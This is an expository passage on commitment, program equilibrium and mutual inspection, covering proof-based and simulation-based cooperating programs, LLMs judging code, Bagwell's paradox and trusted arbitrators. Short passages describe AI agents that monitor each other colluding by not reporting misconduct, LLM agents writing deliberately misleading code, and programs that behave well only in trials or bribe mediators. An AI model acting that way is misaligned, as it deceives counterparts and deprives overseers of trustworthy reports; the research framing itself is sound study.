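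The 1993 results have the same problem. The students expected cooperation from about 89 per cent of those who cooperated and 60 per cent of those who defected, a ratio of about 1.5. Cooperation brought a smaller gain in that game, so the ratio needed to be above 2. Half an hour's conversation therefore seems too little to make honesty profitable among strangers who meet at random and cannot refuse to play. People who can choose their partners, or who have known each other for years, may do much better. The few participants in Brosig's study who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly.

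The experiments also don't establish what people are detecting in each other. A friendly conversation may make two people more willing to cooperate with each other, and each may notice this without learning anything about the other's lasting disposition. They may also be relying on what the other says. Sparks and colleagues excluded players who announced that they would defect, because their partners always believed them, but did not exclude other kinds of promises.

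Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) separated some of these clues using a television game show that ended in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Observers estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate, before and after the contestants talked. On average, their estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. The observers correctly expected more cooperation from women and from people who volunteered a promise, so part of this small difference came from clues that have little to do with involuntary signs of emotion.

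Sparks and colleagues note that predictions seem to be less accurate when people watch recordings instead of meeting, or when they talk without knowing that a game will follow. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) reported that people could not detect defectors from small talk with strangers. These findings fit poorly with the idea that a cooperative character shows in everything a person does, but they are consistent with the narrower idea that, when a promise is at stake and someone is there to ask about it, people reveal something about what they will do.

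## Agents that can inspect each other's decision procedures

People read strangers poorly because a person's face is only loosely connected to what they will do. With a computer program, others can read the same text that determines what it does. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) bases a theory of games on a program's double role as a set of instructions and as a file that other programs can read and compare.

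### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each party writes a program to act for it in an underlying game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The parties submit their programs at the same time, and each program then receives the other's text as input and chooses an action. These actions determine the payoffs. Nobody can change a program after submitting it, so submitting one is a binding commitment that the other party's program can read in full. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs from which no party gains by switching to another program.

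Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other side loses 1. If B submits this program and A submits an exact copy, both cooperate and A gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, so A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. The copy is therefore A's best response, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both sides cooperate in this equilibrium, even though they meet only once and neither cares about the other.

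Defecting still yields a higher payoff than cooperating against any fixed action. But in a program game, B's program responds to changes in A's program, so A cannot change its program while holding B's action fixed. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, because neither responds to changes in the other.

The exact-match program makes a *conditional commitment*, one whose content depends on what the other side does or has committed to. Such commitments are common outside computing. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a shop that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor. If every shop does this, no shop can win customers by undercutting the rest, so they can all charge the monopoly price.

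Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A newspaper could enforce this by accepting only advertisements that fix a definite price in response to every advertisement a competitor might place. Tennenholtz's program meets the same requirement because it only compares two texts, so it always finishes.

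### The commitment folk theorem

Under conditional commitments, a player will not accept less than its *minimax* payoff, which is the most it can get when the other player tries to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0, because a player's best response to defection is to defect too.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many strategies, some set of commitment devices can support every feasible combination of payoffs in which each player gets at least its minimax payoff. Feasible combinations include averages that the players could reach only through a joint lottery. Either player can ignore the devices and play the original game. Game theorists call this result a *folk theorem* because it resembles an older one about endlessly repeated games that circulated before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players can punish a defector in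 later rounds, whereas a conditional commitment includes the punishment from the start.

One of their examples resembles a dispute over something indivisible. Two players can each fight for it or give it up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both give up, both get 0. Fighting is better whatever the other does, so both fight and get 2. Tossing a coin to decide who gives up would give each an expected 5, but the loser would then want to fight, as with Powell's indivisible prize.

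The proof uses devices that can run the lottery and enforce its result. Each player's device contains the name of a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same plan, they add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to decide the lottery. If one player picks its number at random, the other cannot change the lottery's odds. If the devices name different plans, both use their fallback actions. In this game the fallback is to fight, so a player who rejects the coin toss gets at most 2.

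Tennenholtz had already proved a weaker folk theorem, which covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. In the game above, the highest equal payoff they could reach this way is an average of 3.125 each, instead of 5, with each player fighting with probability 5/8.

Kalai and colleagues stress that their devices are mathematical constructs, and that whether anything like them could exist naturally is a separate question. Their simplest example does describe a recognisable situation, in which a divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

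### Why an exact match is too strict

The lawyers only need to recognise each other's type, but Tennenholtz's program cooperates only if the other program's text matches its own exactly. J. V. Howard had proposed a similar program in 1988, and another paper called *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) recalls his remark that a few extra spaces would be enough to stop it recognising a copy of itself. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of someone from another community who writes a slightly different version. The two programs would defect against each other, although both programmers wanted to cooperate with people like themselves.

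Programs could avoid the need for identical text by comparing what they do, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Van der Hoek and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the programs to simple decision trees, which other programs can reason about automatically. They show that two such programs can cooperate even when their texts differ.

The agents can also keep ordinary programs if A checks only whether B's program will cooperate with it, rather than whether the two programs are equivalent. A's program could try to find this out by proving that B's program will cooperate, or by running B's program and observing what it does.

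### Cooperating after finding a proof

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches all proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

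The proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If the other program always cooperates, DupocBot finds a short proof of this and cooperates. The outcome is harder to see when two copies of DupocBot play each other. The first cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. No finite proof could contain this endless chain, so one might expect both searches to fail and both copies to defect.

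DupocBot and its copy cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".

1. Suppose S has a proof that is short enough for DupocBot to find.
2. DupocBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
3. The first two steps rely only on DupocBot's text, so the proof system can reproduce them. It can therefore prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", without yet having proved S.
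4. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
5. So S has a proof. If the length limit is high enough, both copies find it and cooperate.

Löb's argument for the fourth step uses a second statement, L, constructed to be equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can also prove that L has a proof. Together, these two results imply S, so S has a proof, and by step 3 S is true. So if L has a proof, then S is true, which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it can prove L. Since L has a proof, S follows.

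A proof might exist but be too long to find within the length limit. Duclaux and colleagues prove that two copies cooperate for every limit above some threshold, but they do not calculate the threshold.

The argument works because a proof of cooperation would cause DupocBot to cooperate, while a proof of defection would not cause it to defect. The reverse is true of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than DupocBot, because a proof that they defect would cause them to defect.

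Two DupocBots form a program equilibrium. Each side gets 2 and could get more only by defecting while the other side's DupocBot cooperates, which never happens. Unlike exact matching, this does not require the programs to have the same text, so programs written by different people can cooperate if the necessary proofs are short enough. That condition is very hard to meet in practice. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. Even for simple programs, checking every proof up to the length limit would take far too long, so researchers work out what DupocBot would do without running it.

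### Cooperating after a simulation

Running the other program is easier than proving things about it, but if each program begins by simulating the other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates without simulating with some small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program does against it and copies that action.

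Suppose two copies meet and e, the probability of cooperating at once, is 0.1. The first copy either cooperates at once or simulates the second, which either cooperates at once or simulates the first, and so on. The chain contains nine simulations on average, and the probability that it goes on for ever is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program repeats the action it simulated, so two copies always cooperate.

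Suppose B submits this program and A submits one that always defects. With probability e, B's program cooperates and A gets 3. Otherwise, B's program simulates A's, finds that it defects, and defects too, so A gets 0. A therefore gets 3e on average. A would get 2 by submitting a copy of B's program, so always defecting is worse for A if e is below 2/3.

A might try defecting only some of the time. If A's program cooperates with probability x, B's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)x. B's cooperation is worth 3 to A, and A's own cooperation costs it 1, so A gets

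3[e + (1 − e)x] − x = 3e + (2 − 3e)x.

When e is below 2/3, A's expected payoff increases with x and reaches 2 when A always cooperates. When e is above 2/3, A does best by always defecting. This assumes that A's program cannot distinguish a simulation from the real game, which is true in a program game because the program receives the same kind of input in both.

The limit of 2/3 also follows from Gauthier's condition for translucent people. Two of these programs always recognise each other, so p is 1, and a program that always defects exploits them with probability e, so q is e. When almost everyone cooperates, p/q must exceed 1.5, so e must be below 2/3. If half the population always defects, e must be below 1/2. A lower e reduces defectors' gains but requires more simulations. When e is 0.01, a defector earns only 0.03 on average, but two copies need an average of 99 simulations.

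Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the program, simulations take the place of earlier rounds. The program also works against opponents that nobody can interpret, because it only has to run them.

The simulating program can even cooperate with DupocBot. If DupocBot cooperates, the simulating program certainly does too, either outright or by copying. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make its own conclusion true by leading DupocBot to cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

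With three or more parties, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates two others, every simulation sets off 2 − 2e more on average, which is nearly two when e is small. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many imaginary rounds have already taken place, then simulates every program in those earlier rounds, and the simulations stop when they reach the first. With this shared randomness, the programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each party more than its minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without it, no simulation-based programs can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-match programs can.

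### Machine-checked proofs and a contest between eight programs

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and statements themselves, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The checked results include a proof that two DupocBots cooperate with each other.

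Another result is that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which settles a question that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

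The project also found an error in the 2022 paper, which had described one program as cooperating with unconditional cooperators. By Löb's theorem, that program defects against every opponent. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question in logic, roughly whether a system can prove that a proof search has failed, using a proof no longer than the search allowed.

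They then asked which programs would do well against each other, using the same payoffs as here. The main analysis has eight programs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| TitForTatBot | if the other cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | if the other defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | if the other cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
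| EBot | if the other defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a simulated EBot |
| DupocBot | if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | if it finds no proof that the other will defect against it |

The equilibria, in which each side may choose its program at random, fall into three groups:

| Group | Example, with both sides choosing alike | Both cooperate | Average payoff |
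|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot | always | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 61% of the time | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot | never | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each side chooses DupocBot at least one time in nine. Each side needs a program like this to deter exploitation. For example, if one side chose CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time and DupocBot otherwise, the other could earn more than 2 by submitting DefectBot.

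Duclaux and colleagues simulated a process in which programs that earn more than average become more common, to see which group a population would reach. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent, and in 955 of them it coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Once the defectors are gone, these three programs earn the same, so none drives out the others.

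The result is fairly robust. When the researchers added two programs, one that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and one that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, 97.5 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation within the simulated time. When they assumed the opposite answer to the open question about proofs, 95.9 per cent did. But the researchers chose the programs, and a population can select only from those. None of the eight is designed to hold out for more than an equal share, so the contest shows how a population might escape mutual defection, but not how its members would divide a gain. It also gives every program its opponent's exact text, an assumption the researchers later relax.

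Third parties do not always want agents to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents that people have assigned to check one another. For two such agents, "cooperating" may mean that neither reports the other's misconduct.

### Language models that read programs

DupocBot's search is impractical, but a language model can read a program and judge what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asking models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. It still got 84 per cent right when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their names. Models did worse on programs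 that make random choices.

Those models are now well behind the best available. The test is also easier than the problem DupocBot faces, because the opponent is fixed and does not read anything. An error rate of 12 per cent might still be low enough for cooperation. If a reader always recognised cooperative programs and mistook 12 per cent of defectors for cooperators, a defector would earn 0.36 on average, far below 2. But that calculation assumes random errors, and a party that wants to be misread can look for code that reliably fools the reader.

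In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The programs played ten matches of ten rounds each, and between matches the agents saw each other's code and wrote new programs. The programs could also read their current opponent's code while running. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other side, and some to use deception where it helped.

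The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to what the other program has done and ignore its code. A second model judged only 9.9 per cent of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program, so the agents were still reacting to each other, but mostly by rewriting their own code between matches. Much of the agents' cooperation may therefore have come from ordinary reciprocity, which does not require programs to inspect each other.

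Only the agents with permission to deceive often wrote code designed to mislead, yet they did not substantially outperform their opponents. A simulation based on the average payoffs also tested which kind of agent would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In a harder game, where players move around a grid collecting coins and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced both kinds.

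In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the best response it could to the other side's code, then revise it using the payoffs and tests of whether the code ran properly. This worked in several coordination games and in a grid game where agents gather food together. Both sides gain from understanding each other in these games, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model could safely rely on the code of an opponent with a reason to cheat.

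Agents may also be unwilling or unable to show their code. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, consider this a serious obstacle and suggest a simpler procedure. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if every agent commits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium without any agent revealing how it decides. The procedure requires something that can enforce the plan, which in their experiments is the simulated environment.

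### Many equilibria remain

The folk theorem shows that inspection makes many outcomes possible, so it predicts very little about which one will occur. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs can support mutual cooperation, but they can also support an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A cooperates only 40 per cent of the time. A then gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 on average and B gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. If A's program defects whenever B departs from this arrangement, B does better to accept the 0.2. The reverse arrangement and mutual defection are also equilibria.

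In the earlier example with a prize of 100, either side can secure 40 by fighting, so programs can support any split that gives each side at least 40. These splits were already equilibria when the two sides simply wrote down their demands, so letting programs read each other does not narrow the bargaining range.

Suppose A's program demands 55 if it can prove that B's program will accept 45, and otherwise fights. If B's program accepts 45, they have an agreement. But B may submit the mirror image of A's program, demanding 55 for itself. Neither program can then prove that the other will accept 45, because neither will, and they fight for 40 each. They fight because A and B wanted different terms, not because either program misread the other or depended on how the other's code was worded.

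If B could read A's program before writing its own, B would accept 45, and A would have the advantage that Schelling attributed to whoever commits first. When the parties submit their programs at the same time, they need another way to coordinate. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to manage this if they can talk beforehand, as people usually do. Talking works well when both would be happy with almost any contract. But the seller prefers a high price and the buyer a low one, and each can announce that it will sign only a contract at the price it prefers.

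## What happens when observation is imperfect

The programs in the contest received each other's exact text, but people and firms seldom observe each other so accurately. A rival may mishear an announcement or get a false report about a contract. In a well-known example, even a small chance of error seems to destroy a commitment completely.

### Bagwell's paradox

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether moving first still helps when the other side sees the move with some error. In his example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who modelled firms that choose their output in turn and at the same time. With the leader's payoff first, the payoffs are:

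| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to C is C, so each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the follower does best by copying it. The leader then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it plays S and gets 1 more than when they choose at the same time.

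Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, s or c, which is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it will take a c signal for an error and play S anyway. The leader can then get 6 by playing C, so this is not an equilibrium. If the follower is certain that the leader will play C, it ignores an s signal in the same way, and the leader does best by playing C. In the only equilibrium without randomising, therefore, both play C and get 4. The same is true if the signal is wrong one time in a million.

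The follower relies on what it already believes about the leader's plan, not on what it sees. Its prediction is correct but would be the same if the leader did something else, so the leader gains nothing from being predicted.

The paradox therefore requires a follower who trusts its theory of the leader more than the signal it sees. Suppose that a leader who means to play S slips and plays C 2 per cent of the time. The follower then sees a c signal after a misread S with probability 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1 per cent, and after a real C with probability 0.02 × 0.99, or about 2 per cent. The follower should believe the signal and play C, which gives the leader a reason to aim for S. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, credit the economist B. Adolph with the finding that such slips restore commitment. In this game, slips restore commitment whenever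 they are more common than misreadings.

### A leader who randomises

Commitment can also survive without slips. In their reply to Bagwell, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomise. When the signal is 99 per cent accurate, one such equilibrium looks like this:

- The leader plays S with probability 0.99.
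- The follower plays S after an s signal.
- After a c signal, the follower plays S with probability 0.49 and C otherwise.

A c signal is now equally likely to be a misread S (0.99 × 0.01) or a real C (0.01 × 0.99). Guessing wrong lowers the follower's payoff by 1 in either case, so it is willing to randomise. The follower responds with S 99.5 per cent of the time if the leader plays S, and 49.5 per cent if the leader plays C. The leader gets 3 + 2 × 0.995 = 4.99 from S and 4 + 2 × 0.495 = 4.99 from C, so it is willing to randomise too. It keeps almost all of the 5 it would get if the follower observed its move perfectly.

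Less accurate signals reduce the leader's payoff gradually at first:

| Accuracy of the signal | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after a c signal | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | always | never | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 75% | up to 75% | never | 4.50 |
| Between 50% and 75% | never | never | 4 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria at each level of accuracy and found the same cut-off at 75 per cent. The cut-off arises because, even if the follower always believes the signal, the leader gets 3 + 2p from S and 6 − 2p from C, where p is the signal's accuracy. S is therefore better only if p is above three quarters.

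There is also a third equilibrium when observation is 99 per cent accurate, in which the leader plays S only one time in a hundred and gets about 4.01. The game therefore has equilibria with and without a working commitment, and we need a reason to expect one kind rather than the other. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of how rational players select among equilibria, under which they select the one that gives the leader 4.99.

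But that equilibrium is delicate, because the leader does equally well from S and C and so has no reason to keep to exactly 99 per cent. Oechssler and Schlag examined whether populations would learn to play it, using a simplified version of the game. In the most common model, where more successful strategies gradually spread, populations that start near the equilibrium in which commitment works circle it without settling. Populations that start near the equilibrium where both play C do settle there, and the range of starting points that lead to it does not vanish as the noise approaches zero.

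Oechssler and Schlag also considered finite populations in which people imitate success or respond to what others are doing, with rare random changes. If the population is large enough (over a hundred when the error rate is 1 per cent), it ends up playing C almost all the time. Only one of their models, in which everybody moves continuously towards the best response to the whole population, always leads to the working commitment. They think this model assumes unrealistically well-informed players.

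Other economists asked whether randomising helps beyond this example. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in almost all games of this kind, with any number of leaders and followers, a little noise leaves at least one of the original outcomes nearly unchanged. But Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that this fails if the leader must first buy something essential from a supplier who sets the price. A leader randomises only if its options are exactly equal in value, and a profit-seeking supplier has no reason to keep them equal.

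### What people do with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for money. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and hid it inside an envelope. A draw from an urn of 100 numbered chips determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong signal on the outside. The follower chose, then opened the envelope. Nobody played with the same partner twice.

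| Accuracy of the signal | Leaders who played S in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that leaders will learn to play C, but they learned to commit instead. By the end, commitment was even more common with slight noise than with none, apparently because the students playing without noise got bored and tried something different.

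Followers mostly trusted the signal. After an s signal they played C only 16 times in about 210. Leaders noticed this and played S more often. Huck and Müller conclude that the students may have been approaching van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, since the share of leaders playing S in the last round was statistically consistent with it.

The followers' behaviour fits that equilibrium less well. It requires them to play S after 37.5 to 49 per cent of c signals, but in the noisy sessions they did so only 14 times in 102. They had good reason to believe the signal, because the leader had played C in 92 of those 102 cases. Some leaders kept playing C for their own reasons. In the ten-round session, for example, two played it almost throughout and later said it felt less risky. This kept the c signal informative, as Adolph's slips would. The experiment is therefore good evidence that commitment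 can survive noise, but weaker evidence that it does so in the way van Damme and Hurkens describe.

Leaders also needed practice. When the signal was 90 per cent accurate, only 10 of 31 leaders played S in the first round. A government that issues one ultimatum gets no practice, so its position may be closer to that of leaders in the first round than in the last.

### When looking costs something

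A follower may have to pay to observe the leader's action, for instance by hiring an inspector, even if the observation is then perfect. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking eliminates the value of commitment. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's. A follower who is certain what the leader has done will not pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep to the commitment. Their result covers firms that choose quantities and firms that set prices for differentiated products.

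Randomising can avoid the problem in Bagwell's small example. Suppose looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01. The leader plays S with probability 0.99. The follower looks half the time and copies what it sees, and otherwise plays S without looking. The follower's expected payoff is 2.01 whether or not it looks. The leader gets 5 from S, and from C it gets 4 or 6 with equal probability, which also averages 5. The leader gets the full value of commitment because the follower might be looking. Alice's occasional tests of Bobble's system worked in a similar way.

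Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes, but make them less often the more a mistake would lower their payoff. This is because a follower who knows that leaders make mistakes has a reason to observe what the leader did.

### Undetectable deviations

In all these games the follower can learn something about what the leader did. Duclaux and colleagues identify a condition under which observation is useless. In their model, programs again act for their owners, but each program receives only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. A party has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side and takes any action the party chooses.

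If both parties have undetectable deviations, programs achieve nothing beyond the ordinary game, at least in equilibria without randomising. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and A's program takes action a while B's takes action b.
2. Suppose some other action x would be better for A against b.
3. A has a program that looks the same to B's program and takes action x.
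4. B's program receives the same input as before, so it still takes action b.
5. A therefore gains by switching, so the programs were not in equilibrium after all.

Action a must therefore be A's best response to b, and the same argument applies to B, so the actions form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect. Even detailed observation of A's program does not support cooperation if a defector could have produced the same observations.

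In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one party can deviate undetected. If A can, A's program must defect in any such equilibrium, and B does better to defect than to be exploited. In Bagwell's game, by contrast, the leader, A, can still gain if B can read A's program but A cannot read B's. B sees that A plays S and plays its best response, which is also S.

Testing is a practical example of imperfect observation. If B has seen only how A's program behaves in a set of trials, A can submit a program that behaves well in those trials and however A likes everywhere else. Trials can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish them from the actual bargaining.

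Noise alone does not create undetectable deviations, because a change of program still changes the odds of each signal. It also harms programs less than it harms Bagwell's follower, because a program responds to a signal as its owner wrote it to, while the follower was free to explain the signal away after it arrived. Suppose A and B each submit a program that cooperates if a signal indicates that the other side has submitted the same program, and the signal is right with probability p. Each cooperates with probability p and gets 2p on average. A party that submits a defector instead gets 3(1 − p) on average, which is less than 2p if p is above 0.6. At 90 per cent accuracy, the cooperative program earns 1.8 and a defector earns 0.3. Gauthier's condition for recognising character gives the same threshold of 0.6 when almost everyone cooperates.

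### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information programs need about each other. They gave each of the eight programs from their contest a blurred view of its opponent, and they blurred the view in two ways. One made it hard to tell apart programs that behaved similarly toward the other programs, and the other did the same for programs with similar code.

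Transparency here is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the view removes. At 0 the program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows which of the eight opponents it faces. Learning only which half of the list the opponent belongs to gives a transparency of one third.

A program also needs a threshold for how sure it must be before it cooperates, called its *caution*. With a caution of 0.8, it cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least 0.8 to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. For example, a program might cooperate with DupocBot and TitForTatBot but not with DefectBot, and assign them probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The first two add up to 0.85, so it cooperates. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

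| Caution | Similar behaviour looks alike | Similar code looks alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency, and those that require certainty need full transparency. The amount needed also depends on which of the two kinds of blurring applies. At a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.5, programs can sustain full cooperation if they can tell apart opponents that behave differently, but not if they can only tell apart opponents whose code differs.

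The change at each threshold is abrupt. When behaviour determines the blurring and caution is 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled among four programs and cooperated about a fifth of the time. The change is abrupt partly because a given opponent always produces the same blurred view, so each pair of programs switches from one outcome to another as the view sharpens. Random errors like those in Bagwell's game would probably smooth the change.

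These figures apply only to these eight programs and should not serve as estimates for other agents. They also depend on the answer assumed for the open question about proof lengths. If the opposite answer is correct, high transparency still supports cooperation, but cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency and then stop being able to as transparency rises. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

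### Checking that the procedure shown is the one that acts

An agent that inspects a program also needs to know that it is the program that will act. If A can show B a cooperative program and run a different one, B can't detect the deviation, and even a perfect reading of the program is useless to B. Whether conditional commitments work outside mathematics depends largely on whether anyone can verify that the program shown is the one that runs.

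Leskelä suggests that AI systems that cannot read each other might jointly build a much more powerful system, a trusted arbitrator, to check their commitments. It would only verify intentions, not punish anyone. Because the parties would watch each other build it, none could easily bias it in secret.

It is unclear how much more powerful the arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä points out that humans, with about 86 billion neurons each, still cannot explain most of the behaviour of a worm with 302. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbitrator would also be expensive, and the parties would pay for it only if the agreements it made possible were worth more than it cost. Leskelä thinks they might need it only until they had made the most valuable agreements.

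An arbitrator also has interests of its own. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn that agents unwilling to publish their inner workings may ask a mediator to vouch for them, and may then bribe it to lie. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a party that passes for a cooperator and defects gets 3 instead of 2, so it could offer a bribe of up to 1 for a false certificate. Sun and colleagues argue that a mediator could take the bribe at little risk, because no single agent could prove the fraud.

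A mediator can also exploit what it learns. On blockchains, whoever sets the order of transactions can see a pending trade and place their own ahead of it. In some auctions, the auctioneer can see every bid and insert a fake one to make the winner pay more. Mediators are therefore most useful where someone can check them, or where they would lose more from exposure than any client could pay them.

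An honest report of the leader's action may be too vague to give the leader the full benefit of commitment. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader who can commit only to a set of actions, such as an output between 10 and 20. If the sets are separate ranges that together cover every option, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get with no commitment and with full commitment. If the sets overlap or have gaps, the leader can do worse than with no commitment. Bizzotto and colleagues apply the same analysis to mediators who tell a follower something about the leader's action.

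Agents may not need a central arbitrator if some of them already understand each other. In Leskelä's example, A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of their history. A and C can then make agreements through B. Using such links takes few resources when they already exist, and B could charge for the service.

A chain of trust fails if any link fails. If each link is reliable 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a chain of two holds about 90 per cent of the time and a chain of ten only about 60 per cent. But failures may not be independent, since agents that share components may share blind spots. A may also have reason to trust B to keep its promises without having reason to trust B's judgement of C. Chains seem most promising when they are short and when A can reach C by several separate routes.

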